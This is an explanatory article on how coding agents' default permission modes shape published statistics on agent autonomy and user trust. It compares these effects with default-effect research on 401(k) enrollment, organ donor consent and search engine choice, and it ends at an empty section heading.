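# How default settings affect measurements of AI agent autonomy

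## What do autonomy statistics count, and how does a default enter the count?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal, for example by running commands or editing files. A coding agent does this inside a programmer's project. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The user types a goal in ordinary language, such as "find out why the login test fails and fix it." The model responds with a request to use a tool, perhaps to open a file. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model makes its next request. This repeats until the model outputs a question or a report that the job is done, or until the user steps in. One goal can take dozens of these requests.

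Some of the actions a coding agent requests can do damage. A shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system, can delete files or send private data to a stranger's server. Coding agents therefore check requests before executing them, and under some settings they do this by asking the user. Companies publish figures on how long their agents run unattended and how often users say yes. These figures depend partly on the settings that control the check, though readers often take them as signs that users trust the agent or that it has become reliable. Every product ships with a default, the setting that applies when the user hasn't chosen one, so users who never open the settings menu still contribute to the statistics under conditions the company picked.

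Autonomy here means the extent to which an agent works without a person's involvement, which is different from its ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper describes five roles for the user, from operator, who plans and calls on the agent for help, to approver and finally observer. Changing one setting can turn an approver into an observer without changing the model or the person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a report on how people use its agents, similarly calls autonomy "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

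### The path of one action

The agent with the failing login test reads the test file, edits a source file, runs the tests again, and then tries to download a software library it needs from the internet. Each of these four actions has to pass the permission step.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Code checks actions in a fixed order. Hooks, which are small scripts written by the user or an employer, run first and can refuse an action. Deny rules then block whatever matches them, and ask rules force a question. The permission mode applies next and sets which actions need a prompt and who answers it. Allow rules follow. These are standing permissions that let a class of commands, such as every run of the project's tests, run without a prompt. Reading a file inside the project needs no rule. If an action is still unsettled, the user gets a permission prompt, which is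 a request for yes or no before that one action.

The mode has the largest influence on how many prompts appear. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's guide to the modes, the user must approve most file edits, shell commands and network use. In auto mode, reads and ordinary edits inside the project go ahead, and a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks most other actions. The general term for this is automated review; Codex and Cursor, another coding agent, call theirs Auto-review. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Another mode skips nearly all checks.

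Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can act without asking. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes what the agent can technically do from when it must ask. In the standard preset, Codex reads and edits files and runs commands inside the project folder on its own, but asks before leaving the folder or using the network. These requests go to the user unless the user has routed them to a reviewing model.

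With no special rules in place, the four actions fare as follows:

| Proposed action | Claude Code, Manual mode | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, standard preset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test file | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a source file | User decides | Runs | Runs |
| Run the tests | User decides | Classifier decides | Runs in the sandbox |
| Download a library | User decides | Classifier decides | User decides |

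The same work produces three prompts, none, or one. Neither the user's opinion of the agent nor the agent's skill has entered yet.

The category a session is counted in depends on how the session starts. Claude Code checks for a mode in the command that launched it, then in the settings files, and uses its built-in default only if it finds neither. That default was Manual until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing it with auto mode, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A product can also have several defaults at once. Codex recommends its standard preset in folders under version control, where earlier versions of files can be recovered, and a read-only setting elsewhere. In the code editor VS Code, manual permissions are the default, but sessions that work in a separate copy of the project always allow everything, and an employer can set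 its own default, as Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains. To correct a published figure for the effect of defaults, a researcher has to know which default applied to which sessions.

### Three common statistics

Turn duration, which Anthropic uses for Claude Code, is the time from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Permission prompts are hard to classify under this definition, because an agent waiting for approval has not finished but cannot continue. Suppose a job needs thirty minutes of computing and raises five prompts at regular intervals. If each prompt ends a turn, the job counts as six turns of five minutes, whereas with prompts off it counts as one turn of thirty, so the prompts make the agent look less autonomous. If the clock keeps running during prompts, a user who takes two minutes over each answer stretches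 the job into one turn of forty minutes, and the prompts make the agent look more autonomous. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's analysis of Claude Code logs, defines a turn as a run of activity bounded by human input, which raises the question of whether clicking "Yes" counts as input. Turn durations from two publishers are comparable only if both treat prompts the same way.

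Auto mode can also lengthen turns in a way unrelated to permissions. According to Anthropic, it nudges the model to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

The approval rate is the share of permission prompts that users approve. Its denominator includes only actions that raise a prompt, which depends on the settings. For example, if an agent proposes 100 actions, 60 run without a prompt, and the user approves 36 of the other 40, the approval rate is 90 percent. Now suppose the company changes the default so that file edits run unprompted. If edits accounted for 20 of the 40 prompts and the user had approved them all, 16 approvals out of 20 prompts remain. The rate falls to 80 percent, even though the user made the same judgments about the remaining 20 actions. If the company instead counted all 100 actions, with unprompted ones as approvals, the rate would be 96 percent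 both before and after the change.

Such differences in counting can easily arise from how the logs label decisions. Claude Code can export a record of each permission decision, and Anthropic's monitoring guide lists the possible sources of a decision. One label marks a plain yes at a prompt, another marks a yes with "don't ask again", and dismissing the prompt without an answer counts as a rejection. When a later command matches the saved "don't ask again" rule, an interactive session logs it under "config", the label for decisions made without a prompt, but a non-interactive session logs it as another approval by the user. An analyst who pools the two kinds of session will therefore count some people's single yes many times. The "config" label also covers the active permission mode, the user's own allow-rules and an employer's policy, and the record does not show which one applied. An analyst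 therefore cannot tell from that entry alone whether the user wrote the permission or it came with the product.

The third statistic is the share of sessions on auto-approve, meaning sessions that run with no manual approval of individual actions. If the product ships with prompts on, a session enters this count only after someone has changed a setting. If it ships with automated review on, every session with unchanged settings can enter the count, depending on whether the publisher treats checks by a second model as auto-approval. Publishers may also classify borderline sessions differently. One session may begin in auto mode and fall back to prompts after repeated blocks, while another may run in Manual mode and raise no prompt because the agent only read files. A publisher who classifies sessions by their starting mode will count only the first as auto-approve, while one who looks for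 the absence of prompts will count only the second. Because the statistic counts sessions rather than people, a programmer who opens twenty sessions a day counts twenty times as much as one who opens a single session.

### What else could move the number

If a company reports that turns have grown longer and that more sessions run on auto-approve, readers usually take this as a sign of user trust, meaning that people have come to believe the agent will act well enough without supervision. Agent reliability is a separate matter because it concerns what the agent does, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Reliability can raise these figures by giving a watchful user fewer reasons to interrupt, but a careless user may also leave an unreliable agent running all night. Better performance can even shorten turns because, as Anthropic points out, a more capable model can finish the same work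 sooner.

The tasks may have changed instead. A programmer whose opinion of the agent stays the same might let it run freely on a weekend prototype but inspect every command on a payment system. Large jobs also contain so many steps that approving them one at a time becomes impractical. If the product gains users quickly, the mix of tasks and habits shifts even though no individual user has changed.

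The default also affects the count, as does friction, which is the time, attention and knowledge it takes to answer a prompt or change a setting. The effort of answering prompts gives people a reason to approve them quickly or turn them off, while the effort of finding the right setting gives them a reason to leave it alone. Products differ considerably in how much effort they require. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, says that users of the ChatGPT desktop app must switch on automated review or full access in the general settings before either appears in the permissions menu. Asking for approval is always in the menu. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained that early users of auto mode had to start the program with a special option and then select the mode. Later versions added an answer to the permission prompt for many shell commands that approves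 the command and switches the session to auto mode in one step. After such a change, more people might well use auto mode even if their opinion of it had not improved.

All of these can act at once, which makes the default a potential confound, a factor whose effect is mistaken for that of the thing being measured. In a hypothetical example, two products, A and B, run the same model, and 1,000 programmers are randomly assigned to each. Product A ships with prompts on and B with auto-approve on. In each group, 200 people want auto-approve and 300 want prompts, and all of them will change the setting if they need to. The other 500 keep the default. As a result, 200 people (20 percent) use auto-approve on A and 700 (70 percent) use it on B. A reader who took these shares as a measure of trust would conclude that B's users trust their agent more than three times as often, although the two groups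 are alike and the agent is the same.

### Mechanical and behavioural effects

Economists call the 50-point gap a default effect, a difference in what people end up with caused only by which option was preset. This is the default's behavioural effect, and it comes from the 500 default-followers, who keep whichever option is preset.

The default also has a mechanical effect, which follows from the way the product works once a mode is on. Fewer prompts mean fewer stops, and this holds equally for a user who chose the mode after long thought and for one who never noticed it. To see how the two combine, suppose that a prompt ends a turn and that the average turn of any programmer lasts 4 minutes with prompts on and 10 minutes on auto-approve. Averaged over people, the figure for product A is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 minutes, and for product B it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 minutes. The gap between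 the products is the product of the two effects:

$$\underbrace{(0.7 - 0.2)}_{\text{behavioural}} \times \underbrace{(10 - 4)}_{\text{mechanical}} = 3 \text{ minutes}$$

If either factor is zero, the default doesn't change average turn duration. If every programmer chose a mode deliberately and ignored the preset, prompts would still cut turns short, but A and B would have the same average. The averages would also match if everyone followed the preset but the modes produced equally long turns, even though the share of programmers on auto-approve would go from 0% to 100%.

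Among real users, the 6-minute difference would vary from person to person. The gap depends on the average difference among default-followers, since only their mode depends on the preset. Comparing people who chose auto-approve with people who kept their prompts does not measure that average, because the two groups may also differ in experience, tasks and trust in the agent, and any such differences would affect the result too.

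## What did pension enrollment and organ donation show about defaults?

The two best-known cases of default effects are American workplace pensions and organ donor registers. Early studies of both found that a new default changed the share of people recorded as "enrolled" or "consenting" by tens of percentage points. Later studies measured the money saved and the organs donated, and found much smaller effects, and sometimes none.

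### Automatic enrollment at one company

A 401(k) is an American retirement account run by an employer. The employee puts in a share of each paycheck, and many employers add a matching sum. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large health care and insurance company where employees originally had to enroll themselves by authorizing the deduction, choosing a rate between 1 and 15 percent of pay, and dividing the money among the plan's funds. From April 1, 1998, the company automatically enrolled every new hire at 3 percent of pay and put all the money in a money market fund, a cautious investment with low returns. New hires could refuse, or change the rate or fund at any time. Existing employees stayed under the old rule.

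An employee's default therefore depended on their hire date. Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when each group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. They matched the groups on tenure because participation rose with tenure under the old rule. In the earlier group, 37 percent participated in the plan, compared with 86 percent in the later group.

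The 49-point gap is a default effect only if the two groups were otherwise alike and nothing else changed. But the company also dropped a one-year waiting period for joining the plan. To test whether this mattered, Madrian and Shea compared two groups hired earlier, both of which had to enroll themselves and one of which had gained access sooner. At equal tenure, 48.7 percent of one group and 49.4 percent of the other took part, so earlier access explains very little of the gap.

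Most new hires also kept the preset contribution rate and fund, with 61 percent contributing 3 percent of their pay, all of it to the money market fund. Only about 1 percent of employees hired earlier had that combination, although it had been open to them too. Nearly all of the 61 percent therefore had those settings because they were the default.

Some employees who contributed the default 3 percent would have saved more without automatic enrollment. Among participants, the average contribution fell from 7.4 to 4.4 percent of pay. Part of the fall reflects people who would otherwise have contributed nothing, and Madrian and Shea worked out how large that part could be. Among earlier hires, 4.4 percent had chosen to contribute 3 percent. Automatic enrollment brought in an extra 48.5 percent of employees. If all of these contributed 3 percent and everyone else behaved like the earlier hires,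 52.9 percent of new hires would be contributing 3 percent. The actual figure was 65.1 percent. The other 12.2 percent would probably have joined on their own and chosen a different rate, usually a higher one, because three-quarters of participants under the old rule contributed 6 percent or more.

Even in the first year, the rise in participation overstates the rise in saving. After the change, participation more than doubled, from 37 to 86 percent of employees, but participants' average contribution fell from 7.4 to 4.4 percent of pay. Average contributions across all employees therefore grew by about 40 percent, from 2.7 percent of pay (0.37 × 7.4) to 3.8 percent (0.86 × 4.4).

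The comparison is strong evidence of cause, because one company changed one rule on a known date and kept the plan's financial terms the same. It is weaker evidence of how long the effect lasts. The data end after 15 months, and by then the share of automatically enrolled participants still at the preset rate and fund had fallen from 92 to 57 percent. Madrian and Shea also could not see most of their subjects' other savings. Finally, the new default seems to have influenced the comparison group, to whom it did not apply. Longer-serving employees who joined the plan after April 1998 had to choose a fund themselves, yet they chose the money market fund far more often than colleagues who had joined before. If the default did influence them, the comparison understates its effect on fund choice.

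### How much of the saving lasted

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms over a longer period. Between 2005 and 2011 these firms introduced automatic enrollment, automatic escalation, or both. Escalation raises an employee's contribution by 1 percent of pay each year unless the employee declines. As in the earlier study, the new rule covered only people hired after a certain date, so the paper compares 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

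The main difference is in the outcome measured. For each employee, Choi and colleagues estimated how much retirement money remained after the person quit the firm, excluding employer contributions lost by leaving early and cash withdrawn on the way out. They assumed a steady return of 5 percent a year so that stock market swings would not affect the comparison. Then they calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same balance. This rate summarizes each person's history of joining, changing rates and cashing out in one number, which can be compared between people who stayed for one year and people who stayed for ten.

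Extrapolating from the first year of employment, with optimistic assumptions about escalation, gives an average gain of 2.6 percent of income. The full calculation gives 0.6 percent, or 77 percent less.

The effect shrank partly because employees who had to enroll themselves later did so, or raised their contributions faster, and closed much of the gap. At one firm, the automatically enrolled group was ahead by 2.3 percent of income when the opt-out deadline passed and by 0.6 percent at the end of the first year. For people who caught up, the default affected the timing of their saving more than whether they saved. Employees in general were also less passive than the early results suggested. At the firms that introduced automatic enrollment alone, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since the initial opt-out period.

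Automatic escalation of pension contributions had less effect than expected because many employees recorded as accepting it did not have their contributions raised on schedule. Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler had reported in 2013 that about 85 percent of employees accepted escalation when it was the default. Choi and colleagues point out that most of that evidence showed only that people had not opted out before their first scheduled increase. They checked whether contributions rose on the scheduled date. In a larger sample of 21 firms, contributions rose for 43 percent of employees on the first date, 36 percent on the second and 29 percent on the third. Many of the people whose contributions did rise would have raised them at a similar pace anyway.

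Job changes accounted for most of the rest. Between 43 and 90 percent of employees, depending on the firm, left within five years, and many forfeited employer contributions because they hadn't stayed long enough to keep them. On average, people who left withdrew 42 percent of their balance in cash. The law also let employers pay out accounts below $1,000 without asking. Automatic enrollment creates many small accounts, so automatically enrolled employees who left lost a larger share of their balances than other employees who left.

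These estimates come from a small sample of nine firms, and the groups hired before and after often differed in age and pay, though Choi and colleagues adjusted for this. The calculation also assumes that everyone who leaves moves to a firm with the same kind of plan and behaves there as before. But the general result doesn't depend on the low take-up of escalation. When Choi and colleagues substituted the higher acceptance rates reported by Vanguard, a large plan administrator, the gain was still only 0.9 percent of income for escalation alone and 1.1 percent for the two policies together.

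Defaults still increased saving. At the firms that introduced automatic enrollment alone, the lasting gain was 0.6 percent of income, about a fifth of what the comparison group saved. That is a respectable effect for changing a form, but much smaller than one would expect from the rise in participation from 37 to 86 percent.

### The famous gap in organ donor consent

Countries handle consent to organ donation in two main ways. Under an opt-in law, people count as donors only if they have registered. Under an opt-out law, also called presumed consent, they count as donors unless they have objected. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein proposed that switching from opt-in to opt-out could save many lives. Their article spurred research on defaults, according to *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019).

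In an online experiment, 161 people imagined that they had just moved to a new state. The opt-in group read that residents there were not organ donors by default, and the opt-out group read that they were. Both groups could confirm or change that status. A third group had no default and had to choose. In the opt-in group, 42 percent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 percent in the opt-out group and 79 percent in the group without a default. Changing the status took one mouse click, so physical effort can hardly explain the difference.

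This experiment gives stronger evidence of cause than any comparison of hiring years, because it assigned the wordings to participants at random. However, it measured only answers to a hypothetical question. No one joined a register, and no family or hospital had to act on the answers.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent rates in 11 European countries. According to *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024), consent averaged about 15 percent in the four opt-in countries and 98 percent in the seven opt-out countries. The chart of these figures became famous, and people often misread it. In *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, Collins quotes the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, who described the chart as showing the percentage of people "willing to donate their organs".

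Opt-in countries counted people who had signed up, while opt-out countries counted everyone who hadn't objected, including people who had never thought about donation or didn't know the register existed. If nobody in a country had an opinion or filled out a form, its rate would be 0 percent under an opt-in law and 100 percent under an opt-out law. Much of the gap therefore comes from the counting rule, just as an agent's approval rate rises if the publisher counts unprompted actions as approvals.

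Johnson and Goldstein also compared actual donations in 17 European countries from 1991 to 2001. After adjusting for differences in transplant facilities, education and religion, they found that opt-out countries had 16 percent more deceased donors than opt-in countries (16.4 versus 14.1 per million inhabitants). This difference was much smaller than the one in recorded consent, which was more than sixfold.

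### Did opt-out laws produce more donors?

Comparisons between countries mostly find higher organ donation rates under opt-out laws. Steffel and colleagues reviewed 14 studies that tracked several countries over time or compared them directly, and found rates roughly 30 percent higher on average under these laws. The difference varied widely, and their tables list three of the 14 studies as finding no difference or nothing conclusive. Several others did not adjust for differences between countries. Even careful adjustment cannot establish whether the laws themselves raise donation rates, because countries that adopt them may also be the ones that invest in transplant surgery or have a public that favours donation.

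Comparing donation in one country before and after a change of law removes the fixed differences between countries, but trends can distort the result. Donation has been growing in many places for other reasons, such as better coordination between hospitals, and a simple comparison includes that growth in the law's apparent effect. Most of the before-and-after studies in the review by Steffel and colleagues found increases, some above 100 percent, but these studies typically didn't adjust for the trend. In Chile, however, donation fell 29 percent in the two years after the law changed.

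Dallacker and colleagues tried to address both problems by fitting a statistical model to the annual number of deceased donors in five countries that had moved from opt-in to opt-out (Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales). The model allowed each country its own starting level and yearly growth rate, and accounted for disruption from COVID-19. The odds that a member of the population became a donor grew by about 2.7 percent a year regardless of the law. The switch itself was associated with a 1.7 percent decrease in those odds, with plausible values ranging from a 6.6 percent decrease to a 3.5 percent increase. To test whether opt-out laws work slowly, they also let the growth rate change after the switch, and found no acceleration.

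The title of their paper is stronger than the data justify. Only five of 39 opt-out countries had usable records, because most had changed their laws before reliable counting began or had presumed consent in practice before it became law. The analysis also left out countries that kept opt-in, so it relied on each country's earlier trend to predict what would have happened without the switch to opt-out.

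*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in donation in six countries that switched to opt-out (Argentina, Slovakia, Wales, England, the Netherlands and Scotland) with changes in 18 that kept opt-in between 2000 and 2023. The estimated effect of switching was an increase of 1.2 deceased donors per million people, or 7 percent, which could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty range runs from a small fall to a rise of about 18 percent, which includes the 16 percent that Johnson and Goldstein found. A modest benefit is therefore still possible, but the range rules out an effect close to the size of the consent gap.

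Their more surprising result is that the number of living donors, such as people who give a kidney to a relative or friend, fell by 4.6 per million, or 29 percent. In survey experiments, Güntürkün and colleagues found that people under an opt-out rule were more inclined to think the supply of organs was already sufficient, which may explain the drop. The 29 percent figure deserves some caution because three of the six countries switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals and may not have affected all countries' transplant programmes equally.

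### Why consent on record does not become a transplant

A donor register has an effect only if someone dies in circumstances that permit donation, a hospital is equipped to act, and the family does not refuse. Steffel and colleagues note that families almost always make the final decision, officially or unofficially. Dallacker and colleagues point out that if doctors respect the wishes of both the deceased and the relatives, opt-in and opt-out laws lead to different outcomes only when neither has expressed a preference. They cite an analysis of such scenarios in which a switch to opt-out, on its own, raised organ recoveries by 0 to 5 percent.

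A made-up example shows how a large gap in consent can disappear before donation. Take 100 potential donors in a country where 20 people have signed up, 4 would object if the law gave them a reason to, and 76 would never fill in a form. Suppose families agree to donation 90 percent of the time when the person signed up and 50 percent of the time when the person left no record.

| | Opt-in law | Opt-out law |
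|---|---|---|
| Consenting on record | 20 | 96 |
| Donors among those who signed up | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Donors among those who left no record | 40 of 80 | 38 of 76 |
| Donors among those who objected | – | 0 of 4 |
| Total donors | 58 | 56 |

Recorded consent rises by 76 points, but the number of donors falls by two. If the new law made signing up seem unnecessary, so that only 10 people signed up and 86 left no record, the number of donors would drop to 52. This is a real possibility, because Steffel and colleagues report that people in opt-out countries of the European Union were less likely to register a wish to donate. The law could also increase donation if relatives of people who left no record took the presumption of consent as a reason to agree.

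The limited evidence suggests that families treat a signature differently from silence. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite data from 2010 to 2012 for New England, where people have to sign up to be donors. Among medically suitable brain-dead patients, organ recovery was 33 to 44 percentage points more common if the patient had registered. Some of that difference may arise because people who register tend to have relatives who also favour donation. Dallacker and colleagues point to psychological experiments in which participants took presumed consent as a weaker sign of a person's wishes than an active choice.

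England adopted opt-out consent for organ donation in 2020. Campaigners had suggested that it could save 700 lives a year there, according to *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales*. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* reports that by 2025, 37 percent of potential donors whose status was known had opted in and about 3 percent had opted out. The other 60 percent or so had registered no decision, so the presumption of consent applied to most of the group. *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* concludes that consent rates have not yet risen in England or Wales. It attributes this to ineffective public campaigns and a law meant to honour both the dead person's decision and the family's right to override it. The Dutch record looks better, with families agreeing in 60 percent of cases in 2021 and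 56 percent in 2025, compared with a peak of 48 percent under the old law. Without a comparison country, these before-and-after figures can't show how much of the improvement is due to the law.

Spain is the usual example of how factors other than the default affect organ donation. It has had an opt-out law since 1979, but Dallacker and colleagues note that donation only began to rise ten years later, which researchers attribute to a national network of transplant coordinators and to training. In 2022 Spain had 46.7 donors per million inhabitants, and *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* finds that England's organ supply is still well below Spain's under a similar legal framework.

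### What a status under a default reveals

In both fields, defaults changed people's recorded status more reliably than they changed the underlying behaviour or preference. Steffel and colleagues describe an experiment with 4,005 British adults in which some participants had to tick a box to visit the official donor registration site, while others had to untick a box to avoid it. The pre-ticked box raised agreement and visits to the site by 53 percent, but fewer than 1 percent of all participants then completed a registration.

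How much a default changes outcomes depends on what has to happen afterwards. A payroll deduction takes effect without further consent, so automatic enrollment increased saving, and the increase shrank only as people changed their contribution rates, changed jobs and withdrew money. Presumed consent to organ donation changes only a record, which relatives and doctors may or may not follow. A coding agent's permission mode is more like the payroll deduction, because it mechanically changes prompts and stops as soon as it is on.

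Donor registers are a better guide than pension enrollment to whether a programmer's choice of mode shows trust in the agent. Under an opt-in law, a signature is good evidence that someone wanted to donate, while a missing signature reveals little. Under an opt-out law, an objection is the informative act. Likewise, if a programmer switched Claude Code to auto mode while Manual was the default, trust in the agent is one possible reason. If a programmer starts in auto mode because it is now the default, the mode doesn't reveal their opinion of the agent.

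## Why do people keep a default, and do software users do so too?

People keep preset options for different reasons, and those reasons affect what we can learn from counting how many people use each permission mode. A programmer who stays in auto mode because the company recommends it has at least formed a view of the company. Another may never have noticed that there are modes, but both are counted as auto mode users.

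### Effort, advice, reference points and inattention

The more effort it takes to change a default, the more people keep it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from organ donation. Chileans could once opt out by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later they needed a notarized statement. Someone with a mild objection might tick a box but probably wouldn't visit a notary. Effort can't explain every default effect, though. In the online donation experiment described earlier, people could change the answer with one click, and the default still had a large effect.

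People also read a default as advice from whoever set it, which Jachimowicz and colleagues call endorsement. The effect of this advice depends on who gives it. They cite research by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever designed the choice.

A default can also become a reference point, an effect known as endowment. People then see the alternatives as gains and losses relative to the default, and they tend to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. In one experiment, Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel made a policy more attractive by labelling it the status quo.

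An inattentive person never compares the options, so even a strong preference for another option has no effect. Delay has the same result. Someone who means to change a setting next week but never does looks the same in the data as someone who is happy with it.

### When is changing a setting worth the trouble?

For people who do compare the options, a simple rule describes the decision. A user changes a setting when the gain they expect exceeds the cost of finding the setting, understanding it and changing it. Take a programmer who now answers prompts and could switch to auto-approve. Switching pays if

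$$n \times T \times (a - r) > c$$

where *n* is the number of prompts per week, *T* is the number of weeks the programmer expects to keep using the agent, *a* is the time it takes to answer a prompt, and *c* is the one-time cost of switching. Trust enters through *r*, the time the programmer expects to lose, on average, by letting an action run unreviewed. Most actions do no harm and a few might cost hours to repair, so *r* is low for someone who trusts the agent and high for someone who doesn't.

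Suppose that a prompt takes 6 seconds to answer, that users consider only the next ten weeks, and that switching modes in either direction takes 20 minutes, mostly spent reading about what the modes do. A light user gets 12 prompts a week and a heavy user 600. Trusting users expect to lose 1 second per unreviewed action, so avoiding a prompt saves them 5 seconds. Wary users expect to lose 7 seconds, so avoiding a prompt loses them 1 second overall.

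| User | Expected gain from auto-approve over ten weeks | Mode if prompts are preset | Mode if auto-approve is preset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, trusting | 10 minutes | Prompts | Auto-approve |
| Light, wary | −2 minutes | Prompts | Auto-approve |
| Heavy, trusting | 500 minutes | Auto-approve | Auto-approve |
| Heavy, wary | −100 minutes | Prompts | Prompts |

The two light users are default-followers. They hold opposite opinions of the agent but always end up in the same mode, because neither would gain 20 minutes by changing it. Among the heavy users, the mode does show who trusts the agent.

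When switching takes less time, people's settings are better evidence of what they prefer. If it took one minute either way, all four users would end up in the mode they prefer. But a company might make only one direction easy. Suppose switching to auto-approve took one minute and switching back still took 20. If prompts were the default, the trusting light user would switch to auto-approve. If auto-approve were the default, the wary light user would stay on it, and the share of users on auto-approve would overstate how many prefer it.

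The rule uses the gain people expect, and a programmer who has never tried auto-approve may misjudge that gain. The rule also applies only to people who consider whether to change the default, and experiments are needed to find out how many do.

### How large are default effects on average?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. On average, presetting an option increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.53 to 0.83. For yes-or-no outcomes, this came to about 27 percentage points.

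The results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed an effect in the opposite direction. Chance differences between samples account for only about 2 percent of this variation. The rest reflects real differences between the studies, so the average effect is a poor forecast for any particular product.

Two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger endorsement (the default looks like a recommendation), endowment (it looks like the status quo) and ease (staying takes less effort than switching). Effects were larger where endorsement or endowment was rated higher, though the endowment result weakened in one statistical check. Ease made no detectable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against concluding that effort is irrelevant. The raters were guessing at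 what went on in participants' minds, and few of the studies varied effort in the way that Chile did. Effects were also larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental decisions.

Such averages may be too high, judging by a 2022 dispute over nudges. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open, and defaults are one kind. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates any average of published results. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected for this statistically in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Their average was 0.04, and Szászi and colleagues got −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect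 of Nudging?* (2026).

These corrected averages cover very different interventions, so an average near zero could include some that work well and many that don't. Maier and colleagues wrote that "some nudges might be effective, even when there is evidence against the mean effect", as quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*. Data Colada objected to averaging such different studies at all, and Maier's team agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the variation is an important issue.

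For defaults, the evidence of inflation is weaker. Jachimowicz and colleagues ran a test that estimates which results are missing from a set of studies. It suggested that eight were missing, with *larger* effects than average, and that including them would raise the overall figure to 0.80. A second test found no sign of bias. Neither result is conclusive, because such tests are unreliable when studies differ this much. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) notes that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent default effects.

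The figure of 0.68 may therefore be too high, but other evidence also shows that default effects exist. Company-wide payroll records showed one in pension enrollment, and a large preregistered field experiment has since found one in software.

### A field experiment with search engines

Google is the default search engine in Chrome, and Microsoft's Bing is the default in Microsoft's browser, Edge. Users have to open the settings page to change the default. Google's dominance could therefore come from real preference, the effort of switching, or inattention. The same explanations could apply to a high share of sessions in auto mode.

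Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tried to separate these explanations. In 2024 they recruited American desktop users and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final analysis covers 1,461 people, 96 percent of whom used Google at the start. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to several groups. One group had to make an active choice, which meant picking a search engine and then following instructions to set it. The researchers offered another group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and then required an active choice. They offered a third group $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone.

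| Group of Google users | Share of searches on Bing, weeks later |
|---|---|
| Active choice only | 2.5% |
| Paid to use Bing for 14 days, then active choice | 22% |
| Paid to make Bing the default for 2 days, then left alone | About 40% |

The active choice removed both effort and inattention, but only 1.2 percent of Google users switched to Bing. When asked why they used Google, however, 56 percent had mentioned that it was the browser's default. People's explanations poorly predicted what they would do without the default, and a survey asking programmers why they use a certain permission mode could mislead in the same way.

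The third group's results show that the default does matter. A month after two days of payment, Bing still had about 40 percent of the group's searches. Among those who kept using Bing and answered an exit survey, 38 percent said they wanted to, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort. The original default had little visible effect because it matched what most people thought they wanted. Among Bing users, 14 percent switched to Google when they had to choose, which suggests that Bing's default had been keeping more people on a search engine they didn't prefer.

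To quantify the mechanisms, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model in which attentive users follow a version of the switching rule above. These users switch if the perceived advantage of the other search engine exceeds the cost of switching, spread over all the time they will benefit. The researchers estimated that 34 percent of users never consider switching, and that everyone else has an 82 percent chance of considering it in any two-week period. The estimated switching cost is less than one cent per two-week period, so inattention explains nearly all of the inertia.

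Switching took very little effort in this study, but it probably takes more in other software. The researchers had just shown the third group where the setting was and how to change it, so these people didn't have to find it themselves. Choosing between two familiar search engines also requires little study. The gap between 22 and 40 percent is also only a rough measure of inattention, because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one, so more people in the two-day group tried Bing.

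Experience with Bing explains the other large difference in the table. The second group made the same active choice as the first, but only after using Bing for two weeks, and many more of them chose it. Their ratings of its quality had risen. A default can therefore change what people believe as well as what they use. If the same happens with coding agents, a preset auto mode will lead some programmers who would not have chosen it to trust the agent, because they will have watched it work unsupervised.

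Allcott and colleagues also used the model to predict that asking Chrome users to choose a search engine when they install the browser would raise Bing's market share by 1.3 percentage points, while making Bing the default on every browser would raise it by 39 points. The first prediction is consistent with the small effect of a choice screen Google introduced on Android phones in the European Union. The second is less certain because it extrapolates from a small group of survey-takers, 136 in the two-day condition, who were younger and better educated than Americans overall.

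### The cost of changing an agent's mode

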